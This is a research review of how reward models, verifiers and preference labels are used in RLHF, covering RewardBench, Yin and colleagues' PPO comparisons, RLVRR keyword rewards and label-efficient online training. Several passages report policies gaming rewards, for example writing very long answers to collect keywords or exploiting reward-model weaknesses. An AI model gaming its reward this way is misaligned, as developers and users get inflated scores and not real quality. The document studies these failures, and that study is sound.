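In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine policies that differed only in which reward model picked their DPO pairs from the same 128,000 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous chatbots, then voted on the policies' answers. All nine reward models were popular and had done well on RewardBench, yet only five of the policies scored above the starting model. The best would beat it in about 55% of votes.

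Reward models that ranked answers more accurately sometimes produced worse policies. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 63% of the time, against 60% for the 7-billion-parameter version. But the policy trained with the larger model scored 1173 on the Arena scale, below both the policy trained with the smaller one (1204) and the starting model (1178). Accuracy on a separate set of human votes best predicted how well the trained policy did. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues focused on the kinds of prompt where each reward model did worst. That figure is probably optimistic, because it is the best of many measures tried on only nine models.

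*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a plateau in similar tests with PPO, where reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. But when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even top-scoring reward models often failed to help.

A substitute that ranks slightly less accurately might therefore train an equally good policy. Equal accuracy may also not be enough, since follow-up likelihood matched the reward model PairRM at ranking but trained a weaker policy.

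### One recipe with different prompts and rewards

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared the policies themselves. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, with the same PPO settings on 5,000 prompts, each used 15 times. Only the reward and the prompts varied between runs, with prompts drawn from competition mathematics, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or chat requests from UltraFeedback.

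Some runs used a verifier, either a set of rules (for mathematics) or a small language model (for the other subjects). Other runs used Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data. It scored whole responses without seeing a recorded answer.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
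| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

In mathematics, the verifier and the reward model performed almost equally well. This was true even when the reward model was used with chat prompts, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics. The verifier had a small lead on the hardest competition problems, 14.3% to 11.7%. In conversation, the verifier runs did much worse. More questions with recorded answers would probably not close that gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with the same small verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

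Yin and colleagues conclude that gains in conversation require a reward model, but their design does not quite establish this. Moving from mathematics with a verifier to chat with a reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 31.3 points. Of these, 4.4 came from switching to the reward model while keeping the mathematics prompts, and the other 26.9 came from then switching to chat prompts. The team could not switch the prompts first, because chat requests have no recorded answers for a verifier to check. The study therefore shows that training on chat prompts matters a great deal, but leaves open whether some other reward would also work on them.

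### Combining the two rewards

Developers can use both a verifier and a reward model. Yin and colleagues also trained on an equal mix of mathematics and chat prompts, and on one kind after the other.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, reward model for both | 78.6% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Mixture, verifier for mathematics and reward model for chat | 81.0% | 46.5% | 76.3% |
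| Mathematics with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2% | 48.8% | 80.3% |
| Chat with reward model, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4% | 52.2% | 80.2% |
| Chat with reward model, then many subjects with verifier | 79.6% | 60.4% | 78.7% |

In the mixture, using the verifier for mathematics seems to improve accuracy but reduce conversational quality somewhat. The accuracy gain may be noise, because a second run with the reward model alone reached 80.6% on MATH-500. The loss on AlpacaEval 2 seems more likely to be real, because that run scored 52.5%. The two-stage runs had twice as much training as the others, which may explain part of their higher scores.

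### How well the result holds up

The gap in conversation also appeared on two other models. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 35.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after training on mathematics with a verifier and 63.6% after training on chat with a reward model. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the scores were 23.3% and 35.1%, up from 20.8% before training. Replacing the reward model with smaller ones from the same family lowered the Qwen3-4B score to about 54%, still well above any verifier run.

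Length and formatting do not explain the gap either. After a statistical correction for both, training on chat with a reward model scored 77.0% on Arena-Hard, and training on mathematics with a verifier scored 62.8%. The main judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the AlpacaEval 2 scores dropped to 21.9% and 8.9%, but the order stayed the same.

These benchmarks nevertheless favour a preference-trained reward, because AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use a language model to choose the better of two answers, and the labels behind Skywork-Reward-V2 record the same kind of choice. Changing the judge helps only if the new one judges answers differently. Testing preference is still appropriate if the goal is to write answers that people prefer, but human votes like those on Chatbot Arena would be stronger evidence.

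Training with the verifier also improved conversation more than one might expect, raising Qwen3-4B-Base's AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3% to 29.9%. Some of this gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. Before verifier training, it reached the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.2% afterward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, gained only 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 from the same training.

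### A different reward for open-ended prompts

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tested a reward that works on open-ended prompts and involves no comparison of responses. Their method, RLVRR, starts from reference answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The same model picks out the key points of each reference and the keywords that express them, about 15% of the text. The content reward is

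$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{len}\big(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\mathrm{len}(K_z^m),\, \mathrm{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

where M is the number of key points, and K_z and K_y list the keywords for a key point in the order they occur in the reference and in the response. LCS is the longest sequence of keywords that occurs in the same order in both. If the reference has "fever, rest, fluids, doctor" and the response has "rest, fever, fluids", that sequence has two keywords and the score is 2/4. The full reward averages this with a style score from short programs, also written by GPT-4o-mini, that check features such as length and formatting.

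Scoring the order of the keywords makes the reward harder to game. When the reward was only the share of keywords present in the response, the policy wrote very long answers to include more of them, and the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

The table compares RLVRR with other rewards, including Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that Yin and colleagues used. The scores are averages over five open-ended benchmarks for Qwen2.5 base models.

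| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR also beat DPO when training began from instruction-tuned models, by 46.4 to 44.0 at the larger size. Training can therefore improve scores on open-ended tasks without a reward model. But at 7 billion parameters, most of RLVRR's lead over the reward model came from IFEval and FollowBench, which test instruction-following. The lead was only 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 on Arena-Hard. Fine-tuning on the references alone produced most of the gain, so much of it came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, whose answers were not used in the reward-model run.

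The random reward barely improved scores on open-ended tasks, so gains there depend on an informative signal. In mathematics, however, it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.0% to 59.7%, about as much as the reward model did, although the 7-billion-parameter model did not improve. Yin and colleagues did not include a random-reward run in their main comparisons. The similar mathematics scores in their study may therefore reflect how easily Qwen models improve more than how informative the reward model is.

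Other signals have worked less well for improving open-ended quality. On long answers, log-probability rewards matched supervised fine-tuning but did not beat it, and training on user logs has mostly given small gains.

### Checking for hidden preference data

RLVRR uses no preference pairs, but it depends on a model that OpenAI had trained with human preferences. Indirect help of this kind is common, so three questions are worth asking of any study that claims to avoid preference data:

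- Had the starting model already been through preference training?
- Did a preference-trained model write, score or filter the training data?
- Did the researchers use preference labels to choose settings or checkpoints?

Yin and colleagues' mathematics run with a verifier does well on all three tests, because the starting model was pretrained, rules checked the answers, and the reported scores come from the end of training. Jiang and colleagues' base-model runs pass the first test but not the second. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama3-70B-Instruct lowered the smaller model's average to 28.9 and did not remove the dependence on preference training, because Meta had used it on that model too. Li and colleagues' reward model, trained on damaged image captions, fails the third test because the team used labelled pairs to choose which layer it reads.

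Even a pretrained model may have learned indirectly from preference labels. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese model family whose late pretraining data included synthetic answers and chat examples. If a preference-trained model wrote such text, the new model can pick up some of its tendencies before fine-tuning.

### Safety and honesty

There is little direct evidence on safety and almost none on honesty. *CleanRM* (2026) trains a reward model on many noisy preference labels and a few clean ones. After GRPO training with this reward model, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.52 on one safety benchmark, compared with 0.287 when the reward model was trained without correcting for noise. This shows that better labels can make a policy safer, but every reward model in the comparison learned from preference labels, so the result doesn't show how methods without them would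 perform.

High scores for conversation do not show that a model is safe or honest. Yin and colleagues gave their models no safety training and warn that optimizing a reward model can amplify social biases in its data. A judge may also prefer a confident false answer to an admission of uncertainty, so studies need to measure honesty separately.

### Making preference labels go further

Developers could also keep preference labels but use fewer of them. In the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Standard RLHF is offline, meaning it collects every label in advance, on the starting policy's responses. Their algorithm updates the reward model and the policy after each batch of 64 labels, so the labels are always for the current policy's responses.

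The algorithm also chooses which responses to compare. The policy generates 16 responses to a prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each estimate which response in a pair a person would choose. The algorithm then requests a label for the pair on which the estimates vary most. If the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." is useless because both give the same answer, but comparing "positive" with "Neutral" is informative.

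Earlier algorithms of this type improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the policy update, which weights each response by

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Here p is the predicted probability that a person would choose the response over the other one in its pair, and ε is a small positive constant that slightly strengthens the push towards winning responses and weakens the push away from losing ones.

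With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The team also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate after n labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where a and b are constants for the method. Setting the two curves equal makes the number of offline labels a power of the number of new ones. For the saving to grow from tenfold to 1,000-fold, that power must be about 2.2, so each doubling of labels under the new algorithm would have to be worth 4.5 times as many under the old one. The offline curve would have to hold up to 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 in the experiment. The tenfold saving is a result, while the 1,000-fold saving is a guess about a range nobody has tested.

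The experiment replaced human labelers with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same model judged the final policies, so a policy that learned the model's quirks would look successful. Using real annotators would also be awkward, because collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds, and each round has to finish before the next begins.

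*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reduces the expert time needed by collecting written criticism. Its method trains a weaker model to reproduce an expert's full assessments, uses that model to reward the policy, and regularly collects new assessments as the policy changes. The paper compares this method with training a policy directly on the expert's scores. For short stories by Qwen3-8B, the method matched the improvement from direct training with a third as many assessments, and achieved about 80% of it with up to 20 times fewer. For research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5, it needed a tenth as many.

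When the weaker model served as the judge without any expert feedback, it achieved only 8% of the improvement on stories and 39% on research plans. Training the judge on the expert's scores without the written reasoning made it much easier for the policy to exploit. Stronger Claude models stood in for human experts, so these savings also need to be tested with people.

If similar savings are possible with human annotators, substitutes for preference labels will have to compete with preference datasets much cheaper than those developers buy today.

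### What developers combine in practice

Technical reports from late 2026 show developers using verifiers for tasks with checkable answers and some form of preference training for conversation. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the team used reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction-following and three kinds of tool use, mostly with rewards that are hard to exploit. They ran RLHF last to give the policy less time to find weaknesses in the reward model.

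Before that final stage, the model won 38.6% of comparisons on creative writing, while another model built on the same base won 60.3%. RLHF raised the model's win rate to 53.0% and its score on hard general prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%. Other monitored scores changed by at most 1.3 points. Earlier stages had made responses longer without making them correspondingly more useful, and none had explicitly checked the final response for harmful content. The team paid for no new human annotation, but it used a Skywork reward model trained on existing preference labels.

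When Chang and colleagues tried a more varied set of prompts, the reward model scored the responses unreliably, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. They therefore kept complex instructions out of the RLHF stage.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each LLM-jp-4 model and then applied DPO to roughly 150,000 response pairs, without using reinforcement learning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored four responses to each prompt, and the team paired the best and worst if their scores differed enough. Safety prompts had separate scoring instructions. The team dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

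*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for conversation in which a language model judges the responses. People rated responses overall and on specific qualities such as clarity and tone. The developers used human labels to calibrate both the reward model and the separate judge that measured the policy's progress.
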